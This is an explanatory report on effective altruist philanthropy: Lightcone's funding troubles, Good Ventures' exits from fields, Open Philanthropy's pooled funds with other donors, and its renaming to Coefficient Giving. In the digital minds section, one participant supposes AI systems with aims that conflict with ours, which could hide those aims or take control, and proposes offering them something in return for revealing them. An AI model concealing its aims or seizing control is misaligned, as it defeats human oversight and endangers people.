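Open Philanthropy withdrew its funding from Lightcone in stages. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* records that it recommended $4.5 million over two years in September 2022. The two-year support of 2023 came to $2.96 million, so the average fell from $2.25 million a year to about $1.5 million. Part of Lightcone's loss came before June 2024, because its work other than LessWrong had received an "exit grant". By late 2024 LessWrong had lost its support too. In its appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone wrote that Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations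 to fund it.

The same appeal contains a very rough estimate of the damage. Lightcone had relied on three big funders, which it treated as if each had provided a third of its money:

1. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed. Lightcone had to return about half of what it had received from the fund, and spent the equivalent of another 15 per cent on lawyers.
2. Open Philanthropy had stopped recommending grants to it.
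3. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still supported it, but at half the previous rate. Tallinn and an associated organisation had provided $1.7 million for the settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grants that the fund's process recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million.

Lightcone concluded that it could count on about half of the remaining third, or one sixth of its 2022 funding. Open Philanthropy's departure caused only part of the fall, but it was harder to absorb because FTX had already collapsed.

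The Survival and Flourishing Fund could not easily make up for the loss of other funders. It asks a group of recommenders to judge applicants, and is strict about conflicts of interest. In the past, about half the recommenders had to stand aside when Lightcone applied, because many of them were friends with Lightcone's staff.

Individual donors kept Lightcone going. In 2023 Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also shrank, with its annual spending falling from $8 million to $3 million.

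In late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It raised just over $2 million by the end of the drive. More donations followed, and Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that the past year's gifts had almost exactly covered the $3.1 million it needed on top of its earnings:

| Use of donations in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
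| Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, postponed from an earlier year | $1 million |
| Lighthaven's operating shortfall, including that year's interest | $0.4 million |

Lighthaven came closer to paying for itself than its owners had planned. It earned about $3.2 million in 2025 from organisations that hired the campus, against costs of $3.6 million. However, about $1.2 million of that income came from a training programme for AI safety researchers that was moving to its own premises.

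Lightcone had balanced its books for a year, but in December 2025 it had less than a month of money left. It needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to close and sell Lighthaven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 per cent to the first $2.6 million of donations, or at most $325,000.

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on a donations website, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal. The amount raised was just above what Lightcone needed to survive. The true total was probably higher, because supporters could also give to Lightcone directly.

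Lightcone attributed its loss of funding to its funders' political and reputational constraints, not to a low opinion of its work. Some support for this comes from Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the earlier grants and who wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for the field and would probably remain so. Lightcone also reproduced a table of results from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing valuable work what had helped them get there. LessWrong cost $46 per weighted point of influence, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Only SPARC had a lower cost per point, although Open Philanthropy had chosen which groups to include partly by how easily it could get their budgets.

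Outside opinion was more divided. One commenter thought LessWrong was an obvious success but doubted that spending more on new features would improve it. Another critic advised against donating at all, arguing that Lightcone spent far more than running the website required and that its head put personal conflicts above shared goals. People could therefore have a low opinion of Lightcone without being concerned about a donor's reputation, but the staff who had assessed its grants do not seem to have shared that opinion.

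Unlike Wild Animal Initiative, where one foundation directly replaced Open Philanthropy, Lightcone had no single replacement funder. Yet Tallinn remained important to it. He helped to finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX settlement, and Habryka has said that a company Tallinn owns holds all the equity in Lighthaven. McCaleb helped both Lightcone and the animal groups. Good Ventures' former grantees had found other money, but much of it came from the few wealthy people already known to these fields.

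### Digital minds

Open Philanthropy had not yet made digital minds research a funding area when Good Ventures decided against supporting it, so no grants had to end. Researchers instead lost money they might otherwise have received. The contributor who described Rethink Priorities' position believed the organisation had missed out on significant funding for this work, but called the estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some money elsewhere, but without long-term commitments.

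Moskovitz understood that the field needed little money at this stage. He hoped for a donor who would also do the intellectual work and explain it to the public. A participant in the June discussion doubted he would get this, because another donor might well be less careful than Good Ventures about how the research looked to outsiders.

How much the delay mattered depends on how urgent the research was. One participant thought most of the questions could wait, since very advanced AI would help people answer them and society was unlikely to settle permanently on a bad answer before then. Another replied that "later" might mean two years into a period of upheaval, when vast numbers of digital minds already existed. This participant thought the research could also be useful sooner. If AI systems have preferences, people might be able to reduce the risk that they take control by offering them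 something in return for revealing that their aims conflict with ours. A third doubted this would work, because an AI would have good reason to suspect a trick.

Other funders have since shown interest, but not on a large scale. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds for effective altruists, said its new Transformative AI Fund would consider work on digital sentience. It expected this and several other subjects together to make up a small minority of the fund's grants.

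### AI policy on the political right

Habryka claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy there, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* around the end of the year. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but said the boundaries were fuzzy, might move, and were far from what Habryka had described. Good Ventures still funded work that involved Republicans, including Horizon, a fellowship programme whose fellows regularly dealt with them.

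The restriction left the field partly open, and its practical effect is disputed. Muehlhauser said it should hardly change what anybody did, because Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend. He invited people with ideas to apply.

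Habryka replied that other donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy sent them, so losing access to Good Ventures still reduced an applicant's chances. He also thought Muehlhauser's team saw few good projects because earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had left the team out of touch with people who could run them. This is a serious objection, because few people will start an organisation if they expect the largest funder to reject it. Muehlhauser's offer gave only those who heard about it a reason to expect otherwise.

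Participants in *Has your organisation lost funding* looked for conservative groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. They found grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration, a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre, and support for a Norwegian think tank's work on foreign aid. These examples disprove the broadest version of Habryka's claim, which covered all policy work, but they are weak evidence about American AI policy after Good Ventures changed its rules.

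The same discussion shows how hard it is to identify projects that failed a stricter test. One contributor wrote that the prediction market company Manifold, the related funding platform Manifund and their conference, Manifest, had never received money from Open Philanthropy. The contributor suspected that the conference's choice of speakers had made them too great a risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation, but also thought the funder had found them hard to assess in their early days. Since they had no earlier grants, there is little reason to count them among the losses of 2024.

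### What reopened in October 2025

The biggest change in Open Philanthropy's update of 1 October 2025 concerned digital minds. Good Ventures would again consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations in that field, although staff were still deciding which programme should handle them and whether to invite applications from the public.

The change for AI policy was smaller. Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre work, and of work in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy and futurism, which study humanity's long-term prospects and the large choices that could affect them. It would decide case by case until it could set clearer rules. A "wider range" implies that some grants in these areas had already been acceptable. In 2024 Habryka had named macrostrategy among the subjects he feared would suffer, but said he did not know the full list. The update was therefore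 Open Philanthropy's first confirmation that Good Ventures had restricted macrostrategy.

Open Philanthropy did not think any of this was "a huge update", because it could increasingly send good projects to other donors. That is plausible for right-of-centre policy, where Muehlhauser had already reported more money than good projects to fund. It is less convincing for digital minds, where Rethink Priorities had found only short-term replacement funding.

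The update did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have reopened those fields since. Lightcone Infrastructure was still excluded two months after the update. It wrote that the Coefficient Giving staff responsible for evaluating it still thought it was probably highly cost-effective, but could not recommend a grant because of their funders' constraints. Lightcone had received a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund but did not expect a second, because the fund's leadership was changing and the new leaders would probably be more worried about being associated with Lightcone.

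## How the multi-donor model works

When Good Ventures stopped funding a field, Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend grants there if they found another donor to pay for them. In June 2024 they were not well prepared to find other donors, and Berger was still advertising for someone to lead that work. By November 2025 Open Philanthropy had a ten-person team for outside donors.

### A plan brought forward

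With Good Ventures close to its planned rate of giving, Open Philanthropy's staff began looking for other donors before the June exits. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) announced in March 2024 that they would try setting up a fund for several donors. They had already worked with the philanthropist Lucinda Southworth, who helped pay for the Regranting Challenge, a $150 million programme that gave money to other grantmakers for projects outside Open Philanthropy's own areas.

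In his post on Good Ventures' exits, Berger wrote that the news had "accelerated our timeline" for advising other philanthropists. He thought more donors would make a field's funding steadier, because some money would remain if Good Ventures left, and because Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on the field once it was no longer such a dominant funder there.

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. Open Philanthropy had turned to other donors when Good Ventures, its main funder, seemed to be nearing its maximum rate of giving, but Good Ventures then increased its giving again. Other donors could therefore give much more without providing a much larger share of the total.

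### The four arrangements

In March 2025 Berger described four ways of working with other donors. They differ mainly in how much of the decision the donor hands over.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the grants | Who pays | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's team | Several donors, so far including Good Ventures | The fund lists its own grants |
| Money added to one programme | The programme's staff | The new donor, alongside Good Ventures | Usually not in the grants database |
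| Tailored list of grants | The donor, from the staff's suggestions | The donor | Usually not in the grants database |
| Advice on choosing causes | The donor | The donor | None |

A pooled fund takes the most work to set up because staff have to define the problem, decide how they would spend the money and persuade several donors to commit to the plan. After that, the fund's team can approve grants quickly. A nonprofit can get its money from one source instead of several, and the donors can share the same expertise.

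A donor can also add money to an existing programme. The Livelihood Impact Fund agreed to do this for Open Philanthropy's new work on economic growth in poorer countries, which was due to direct at least $30 million over three years. Adding to a programme is quicker because nobody has to design a fund or recruit a group of donors, but Berger expected it to raise less money.

Donors who want to choose each grant themselves can ask for a tailored list. Staff look for opportunities that match the donor's interests and explain the case for each one, and the donor decides which to fund. Programme officers had done this informally for years. By March 2025 they had recommended grants worth tens of millions of dollars to dozens of donors, across nearly all of Open Philanthropy's causes.

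Matching grants to donors one at a time is slow, but Berger thought it was worth the effort because it brought recipients more money and a wider choice of funders. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it also used tailored lists of grants in fields where it thought a greater variety of funders was especially important. Such a list is the most obvious route to funding for a project that Good Ventures will not support, although the donor may turn down everything on it.

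Open Philanthropy also advised philanthropists who had not yet chosen a cause, through anything from a short conversation to a long collaboration. This was a small part of its work in early 2025, since nearly all its donors already had fairly definite interests, but Berger thought such advice might account for much of the partnerships' future value. By November the organisation was offering "learning journeys", or tailored study sessions, to donors with the time to study a field and the means to transform it. It also offered help with practical matters such as legal structures, checks on recipients and administering grants.

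### Staff, cost and the minimum gift

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that donors pay nothing for this advice, so Coefficient Giving must cover the staff's time some other way. Liz Givens, who became its first director of partnerships in December 2024, said the donors tended to be individuals with big plans who did not necessarily want to build a foundation or a large team. Tuna said most were not part of the effective altruism community.

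The partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Joe Huston to lead the team and expand its tailored advice.

The organisation also began to seek smaller donors. In March 2025 it typically advised people who wanted recommendations for giving at least $1 million a year. In November it invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and Berger told the Chronicle that there was no firm minimum.

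A donor of $250,000 may need as much individual help as a donor of $1 million, so the lower threshold could make the free service expensive to run. The lower threshold makes more sense because Coefficient Giving also turned every programme into a fund open to outsiders in November 2025, so smaller donors can pay into one of those funds without needing a list of their own.

The new arrangements also made the organisation's work harder to follow from outside. Open Philanthropy generally left other donors' grants out of its database because it did not want to take undue credit for them or have them confused with Good Ventures' grants. Berger acknowledged that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the work. Anyone who added up the published grants would underestimate the total and overestimate Good Ventures' share of it.

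### The Lead Exposure Action Fund

Open Philanthropy's first pooled fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, pays for work to reduce lead poisoning in low- and middle-income countries. Lead damages children's brains and contributes to around one million deaths a year, by Coefficient Giving's 2025 estimate. Before the fund, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, and much of that came from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

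The two organisations had seen promising early results, and Open Philanthropy wanted to do more. Meanwhile, a previous donor partner who was looking into environmental poisons independently decided to focus on lead and suggested a pooled fund. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* credits Southworth with the idea.

When the fund opened in September 2024, its partners had committed $104 million:

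- Southworth
- the Gates Foundation
- the ELMA Foundation
- the Alpha Epsilon Fund
- the Livelihood Impact Fund
- the 10x Better Foundation
- Good Ventures
- other supporters, whom the announcement did not name.

The total was still $104 million in March 2025. By November there were twelve partners, and their commitments had passed $125 million.

Anna McKelvey, who makes grants through the Alpha Epsilon Fund, and her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square, give mainly through such collaborations. She told the Chronicle that this way donors do not have to compete for specialist staff or repeat one another's work.

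Open Philanthropy managed the fund. The team included James Snowden, who had overseen GiveWell's early grants on lead, and Tom Hird, who had a background in epidemiology and later led the fund. The fund had committed more than $20 million by its launch. One grant went to the nonprofit Pure Earth, partly to improve lead-acid battery recycling in Indonesia. Another supported a portable way to test paint for lead.

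Open Philanthropy's *LEAF*, a page in its grants database, records Good Ventures' contribution as $20 million over four years. The other partners had given more than $80 million, so Good Ventures provided about a fifth of the original money. Because Open Philanthropy treated the fund as a grantee that makes its own grants, the database has a single entry for it, and the fund's website lists the individual grants.

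Spread evenly over four years, $104 million is $26 million a year, with $5 million from Good Ventures and more than $20 million from the other partners. The other partners alone would provide more each year than all philanthropists had been spending on lead. Even if Good Ventures had planned to give more before the others joined, total funding for lead must have risen considerably. Some partners may have taken the money from other causes, so overall giving could have risen by less.

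### The Abundance and Growth Fund and its successors

The second pooled fund opened in March 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), it would spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. The fund took over Open Philanthropy's existing work on housing and innovation policy. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors committed more than $60 million. The announcement named only one of these other donors, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

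Good Ventures' half comes to $20 million a year. Berger said it had already been spending about $15 million a year in these areas, so three quarters of its pledge continued existing support, and most of the growth came from the other donors.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a fund to speed up the development of vaccines against Strep A, a bacterium that kills more than 600,000 people a year. It had raised just over $140 million of its $200 million goal for a five-year period. Good Ventures and Southworth contributed again, along with Adam and Abigail Winkel and other donors.

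In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for people to create or expand funds of this kind. Its announcement, *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), offered $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea, and $10 million to $50 million or more for a fund that was ready to operate. The organisation would favour funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors over several years. It hoped the field would become "less dependent on any single funder, including us".

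That offer covered only global health and wellbeing, where the Gates Foundation and other large funders were already active. The three pooled funds were also for health or economic growth. Coefficient Giving's most developed form of joint giving therefore did not cover catastrophic risks, the area where Berger had worried most about relying on one funder.

### How much other donors gave

By November 2025, other donors had given more than twice as much that year as in all of 2024. Their 2025 total was over $200 million, out of more than $1 billion from all donors.

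| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All money directed | Over $640 million | Over $1 billion |
| From other donors | Over $100 million | Over $200 million |
| Other donors' share | About 15 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| Remainder, from Good Ventures | About $540 million | About $800 million |

These figures are rounded minimums, so the remainders are approximate but still show the scale. Other donors' money roughly doubled, but Good Ventures accounted for about $260 million of the $360 million increase in the total.

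The 2025 figure is the latest that separates other donors' money from Good Ventures'. The total has continued to rise. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year. To keep a 20 per cent share, other donors would have to provide about $400 million of that, twice as much as in 2025.

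Other donors may have given more dollars in 2026 and still provided a smaller share of the total, because much of the increase came from Good Ventures. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures were raising that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The September announcement described the increase in Coefficient Giving's global health giving as a "one-off surge" from Good Ventures.

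### How the totals treat pledges

The published totals probably count a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. Berger's 15 per cent referred to funds "raised or directed", and a pledge to a pooled fund is money raised even before the fund spends it.

The amounts for 2024 also fit this reading. Donors other than Good Ventures had committed over $80 million to the lead fund. If tailored recommendations added a few tens of millions, the total would be a little over $100 million, as the organisation reported. If the organisation had counted only a quarter of the four-year pledges, about $20 million, the other $80 million or so would have had to come from other arrangements. That is possible, but the first explanation is simpler.

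Counting multi-year pledges in full makes the yearly flow of money look larger than it is. If $80 million of the 2024 total was for four years and the rest was for one, other donors' money came to about $40 million a year. The 2025 total may also include more than $60 million in three-year pledges to the Abundance and Growth Fund. The reported total could fall in a year without a new fund, even while the existing funds continued to make grants.

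The percentages are less misleading than the dollar amounts because Good Ventures also makes multi-year grants. Its four-year contribution to the lead fund appears in the database as a single $20 million grant from September 2024. If the organisation records every donor's commitments this way, both sides of the comparison include money for later years.

### Where the money went

The Chronicle reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, "mostly toward global health causes". Pooled funds account for much of that money. If Good Ventures' contribution to the lead fund was still $20 million in November 2025, the other partners had committed at least $105 million, or roughly a third of the $300 million. The Abundance and Growth Fund had attracted another fifth.

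This leaves about $135 million for all other work, including contributions to individual programmes and grants from tailored lists. If global health received more than half of the $300 million, at least $45 million of this remainder must also have gone to global health. But Open Philanthropy listed the Abundance and Growth Fund under "global health and wellbeing", so the Chronicle may have counted the fund's work on housing and innovation as global health. Either way, AI safety was one of many causes that shared a minority of the money.

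This pattern probably arose because Open Philanthropy wanted to try its first pooled fund in an area that was "particularly ripe" for one, and in lead poisoning it had an interested donor and encouraging results. Another likely reason is that it could recruit established health funders, such as the Gates Foundation.

### The fungibility problem

If a donor gives Coefficient Giving money for one cause, Good Ventures might respond by giving less to that cause and more to another. The donor's money is then fungible, meaning that it has in effect paid for something the donor did not choose, even though every dollar went where the donor intended.

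Suppose Good Ventures plans to spend $60 million on malaria and $40 million on vaccine research, and a new donor then gives $20 million for malaria. The effect of that gift depends on how Good Ventures responds.

| Good Ventures' response | Total for malaria | Total for vaccine research |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to its plan | $80 million | $40 million |
| It cuts its malaria grants by $20 million | $60 million | $60 million |
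| It restores the original proportions | $72 million | $48 million |

In the first case, spending on malaria rises by the full $20 million of the gift. In the second case it doesn't rise at all, and the donor has in effect paid for vaccine research. In the last case, Good Ventures cuts its malaria grants from $60 million to $52 million, so the gift raises spending on malaria by only $12 million.

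Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to divide money so that an extra dollar does about as much good wherever it goes within a cause, and sometimes across causes. A large gift for malaria pays for the best remaining malaria grants, so the next dollar there does less good. The usual method would then move some of Good Ventures' money elsewhere, without anyone acting in bad faith.

The last row of the table shows the size of this effect under Open Philanthropy's usual logarithmic assumption, which implies that the best division of the money keeps the same proportions whatever the total. A cause with 60 per cent of the budget would keep 60 cents of each new dollar given to it, while one with 10 per cent would keep only 10 cents until Good Ventures had withdrawn all its own money from it. Fungibility would therefore be the greatest concern for small causes.

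Berger wrote in March 2025 that the partners' dollars were not fungible and that treating them as fungible would do the partners a disservice. But he admitted, "We don't yet have clear principles on how we handle potential risks." Open Philanthropy told donors about the problem and agreed on safeguards in particular cases, but it had no general rule. The announcement of its new name eight months later did not include one.

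Good Ventures' published commitments give other donors some protection. It promised $20 million to the lead exposure fund and $60 million to the Abundance and Growth Fund, so the other donors could see how much it would contribute, but not how much it would have given without them. The evidence on this is better for the Abundance and Growth Fund, because Good Ventures' spending in that fund's areas rose when the other donors joined.

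Open Philanthropy at first held back from work on lead because another funder was there. In 2021 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a report on lead that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, but Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that GiveWell, which was already making grants in the field, "had it covered". They made only three grants related to lead over the next two and a half years. Berger later called the long delay a mistake.

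Coefficient Giving applied similar reasoning to future donors in the 2026 surge. It expected large new fortunes to become available for global health, so it concluded that Good Ventures should spend more right away and leave more of the later work to the new donors. It acknowledged that the new money might never come.

The surge could also affect existing donors, because the next gift does less good when Good Ventures pays for more of GiveWell's best opportunities. GiveWell had already lowered its standard for grants earlier in 2026, from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving thought it partly rational for some donors to give elsewhere in response, but urged them not to overreact, since gifts made now would help GiveWell and its charities prepare for larger sums later.

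## The renaming of November 2025 and what changed with it

The lead and growth funds had shown that other donors would fund grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, but many outsiders still thought that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and opened all its programmes to outside donors.

### Why "Open Philanthropy" no longer fitted

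*The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by Coefficient Giving's first director of communications, explains the change. For most of the organisation's history, its staff had worked mainly for Good Ventures, so it was "a fair assumption" that the two were the same organisation. By early 2025 this was no longer quite true, and potential donors needed to know that they could use Coefficient Giving too.

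People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations. Aaron Gertler of Coefficient Giving wrote that some journalists had come to meetings believing it was part of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Some potential grantees thought its staff came from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had in fact given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit laboratory, according to the Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025).

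The word "open" was the other difficulty. In 2014 it stood for a willingness to consider many causes and for unusual transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, and even wrote about the possible drawbacks of new hires. They found they could not keep this up as the organisation grew.

Open Philanthropy began publishing less about its grants long before the renaming. Its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* records that staff wrote in depth about most grants until September 2016, when they stopped doing so by default. In 2023 they stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages. In mid-2025, a few months before the renaming, they stopped writing short summaries of most grants.

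Outsiders could miss internal changes as well. After the renaming, Ozzie Gooen, a member of the effective altruists' discussion site, was surprised to learn that the team that set priorities among catastrophic risks had disappeared in mid-2025. Gooen knew of no public announcement, and the team's former leader confirmed that the team no longer existed.

### From the February meeting to the launch

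The leadership team met in February 2025 to decide whether to keep the name Open Philanthropy and improve the website, or to change both. They chose to explore both options. They would adopt a new name if they found one they loved, and otherwise keep the old one and gradually update the organization's public image.

Open Philanthropy hired a naming agency, which suggested Coefficient Giving. In algebra, a coefficient is a number that multiplies something else, like the 3 in 3*x*, and the staff hoped to multiply the good that a donor's money does. They also liked that "co" suggested collaboration and "efficient" suggested value for money. Tuna said that Berger decided to change the name, in an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy (*Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*).

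Open Philanthropy unveiled its new name to staff at a retreat in October and to the public on 18 November. Good Ventures relaunched its website the same day, with an essay by Tuna and Moskovitz about their 14 years of giving.

Many of the visible changes were cosmetic, such as new colours, simpler menus and footnotes in the margin. The organisation planned to expand its work with Good Ventures, and kept its mission, its method of choosing causes and its priorities in AI. Tuna told the Associated Press that bias and job disruption deserved attention, but that the organisation was better placed to work on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

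### Programmes become funds

The main practical change was that each programme became a fund that outside donors can join. Until November 2025, most programmes were internal divisions that spent Good Ventures' money, although a donor could arrange to contribute to one. Each fund now has its own page, which describes its work and lists the contributors who agree to be named.

Some donors stay anonymous under this rule. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched the $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund, which helps poorer countries adjust their health systems as foreign aid falls. The announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2026) listed Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and "a private donor" as backers.

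The AI safety programme became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and some related work went into the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The two funds divided up the former capacity building programme, which supported people and organisations working on catastrophic risks, including the effective altruism community. Gertler said that the programme's team, structure and areas of work had not changed.

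The conversion therefore made it easier for a second large donor to support AI safety, but it did not bring one in. A fund open to everyone can still get nearly all its money from Good Ventures, and a list of contributors that omits the amounts would not show this.

Donors who choose a single fund also affect how the organisation's money is divided. Gertler wrote that the division might differ somewhat from what the staff would think best, but that "we're comfortable with that". This bears on the worry that Good Ventures might respond to a new gift by moving its own money elsewhere. If Good Ventures always moved enough to restore the staff's preferred balance, there would be no difference to accept. Gertler's comment therefore suggests that the staff expect at least part of a gift to add to the fund the donor picked, but it is not a promise about what Good Ventures will do.

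### What a reader can look up

Before the renaming, one public database covered every cause. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the downloadable version, has columns for the grant, the recipient, the focus area, the amount and the date. Anyone with a spreadsheet could add up a programme's grants or compare causes.

According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy published "almost all" grants, except when publicity might endanger a recipient, help a recipient's political opponents or breach somebody's privacy. However, Berger acknowledged in March 2025 that the database already lacked most of the grants that other donors paid for.

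Coefficient Giving replaced this database with a separate one for each fund. The launch announcement referred to "featured grants", which suggested a small selection, but the current policy is broader: *Our Process for Publishing Grants* promises the "vast majority" of the grants each fund has ever made.

| What a reader may want | Before the renaming | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for one cause | Almost all, apart from those paid for by other donors | The vast majority of the fund's grants |
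| One list for all causes | Yes | No, the reader has to combine the funds' lists |
| A summary of each grant | For most grants until mid-2025 | Only the older summaries |
| A programme's donors | Announced for some pooled funds | Those who agree to be named |
| Grants that other donors choose and pay for themselves | Mostly missing | No stated commitment to include them |

Coefficient Giving describes its practice differently elsewhere. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a guide for grantees, says that basic information about all grants, including the reasons for funding them, goes online by default. Its privacy policy says only that "many grants" will appear. The publishing policy is probably the best source, because it specifically covers the databases and explains when the summaries stopped.

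Recent grants are the hardest to find. Entries usually appear within a few months, but staff sometimes wait for the recipient's announcement, so a total compiled in December 2026 would miss some of that autumn's grants. Some entries also combine several similar grants.

Anyone tracking Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants has to check at least two funds. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, checked the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, but had no figure for the total value of unpublished grants. That missing figure affects any estimate of how concentrated the field's funding is.

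Other records fill only part of the gap. Good Ventures Foundation's tax return covers just one of the organizations that pay for grants. Research papers are also unreliable as a record, because Coefficient Giving tells grantees that they may leave its name out of their acknowledgements.

### The boards and legal entities

Coefficient Giving is a group of legal entities, and the renaming applied to all of them. The governance page listed four bodies on 14 November 2025, four days before the launch, and a copy from April 2026 lists the same four under new names.

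| Old name | New name | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy LLC | Coefficient Giving LLC | Employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants |
| Open Philanthropy 501(c)(3) | Coefficient Giving Research | Employs most of the researchers |
| Open Philanthropy Advisors | Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | Public charity that makes grants and houses funds with several donors |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Social welfare organisation that makes grants |

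The public charity, the newest part of the structure that deals with outside donors, existed before the renaming. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political and charitable funders, dates it to the end of 2024. That is plausible, since the lead-exposure fund had just opened, but the same profile wrongly describes Coefficient Giving as a new organization that split off from Open Philanthropy.

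The company's board did not change. Tuna chairs it, and the other members are Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld. Tuna also chairs the research nonprofit's four-member board, which includes Moskovitz and Berger. By April 2026, Rakesh Mehta had replaced Divesh Makan as its fourth member.

Tuna and Moskovitz hold half the seats on each board. If every member has one vote and a simple majority decides, the couple can block any proposal but need one more vote to pass their own. They can also decline to pay for a grant even if the boards support it.

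None of the outside donors Coefficient Giving has named, such as Southworth or Collison, sits on either board. Hassenfeld is chief executive of GiveWell, and his seat reflects the organisation's origins there. Tuna, in turn, sits on GiveWell's board.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy still stated on its governance page that Tuna and Moskovitz "account for most of our grantmaking and cover our operational costs". Because the couple paid for the staff, the organisation could advise other donors for free. By April 2026 Coefficient Giving had removed the sentence and moved the Good Ventures Foundation from first to last in its list of grantmaking bodies. The new page shows less accurately where the money comes from, since Good Ventures still provided about four fifths of it in 2025.

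Which entity makes a grant can matter to the grantee for tax reasons. Many American charities have to show that enough of their income comes from the public, or the tax authorities may treat them as private foundations, which face stricter rules. According to Coefficient Giving's guide for grantees, grants from its donor-advised funds count as public support, while those from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund do not. A nonprofit could therefore pass the test largely with money that Tuna and Moskovitz had put into a donor-advised fund, so passing is weak evidence that it could survive without them.

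### Reactions to the name

Coefficient Giving's launch press release (2025) quoted Bill Gates, who called Open Philanthropy "a fantastic partner" and thought the change could bring other donors into neglected areas. The Gates Foundation was already a partner in the lead-exposure fund, so Gates was not a neutral source.

On their discussion site, effective altruists were less enthusiastic about the name, although several found the reasons for a change convincing. One commenter thought "coefficient" sounded nerdy and complicated and that most people did not know what it meant. Another was wary of any name that needed a long explanation, because most people would never hear the explanation. This commenter would also have liked evidence that the agency had tested the name on its intended audience.

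A third asked whether broad appeal mattered to an organisation that was mainly looking for multimillionaires. Someone replied that most multimillionaires do not like "clunky nerd stuff" either. Someone else argued that a name only has to be distinctive and memorable, since people stop thinking about an organisation's name once they hear what it does. That seems right for donors who will spend months talking to the staff before they give, and it suggests that the name is unlikely to have much effect on how many of them join.

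A long-standing member of the movement complained that its organisations changed their names too often, and that this cost money, confused people and lost the reputation built under the old name. Hardly anyone in the discussion addressed the conversion of programmes into funds.

Some people still link the organisation with a single source of money, despite its new name. In September 2026 Smith told Berger that some saw Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation" because it was a favourite of executives at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Berger rejected the description and said that the organisation did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

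### Distance from effective altruism

Gertler expected effective altruists to ask whether the renaming would change the organisation's relationship with them, and answered "Nope". He said Coefficient Giving still saw them as sharing many of its goals. It would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps the movement grow, and had no plans to narrow its giving, he added.

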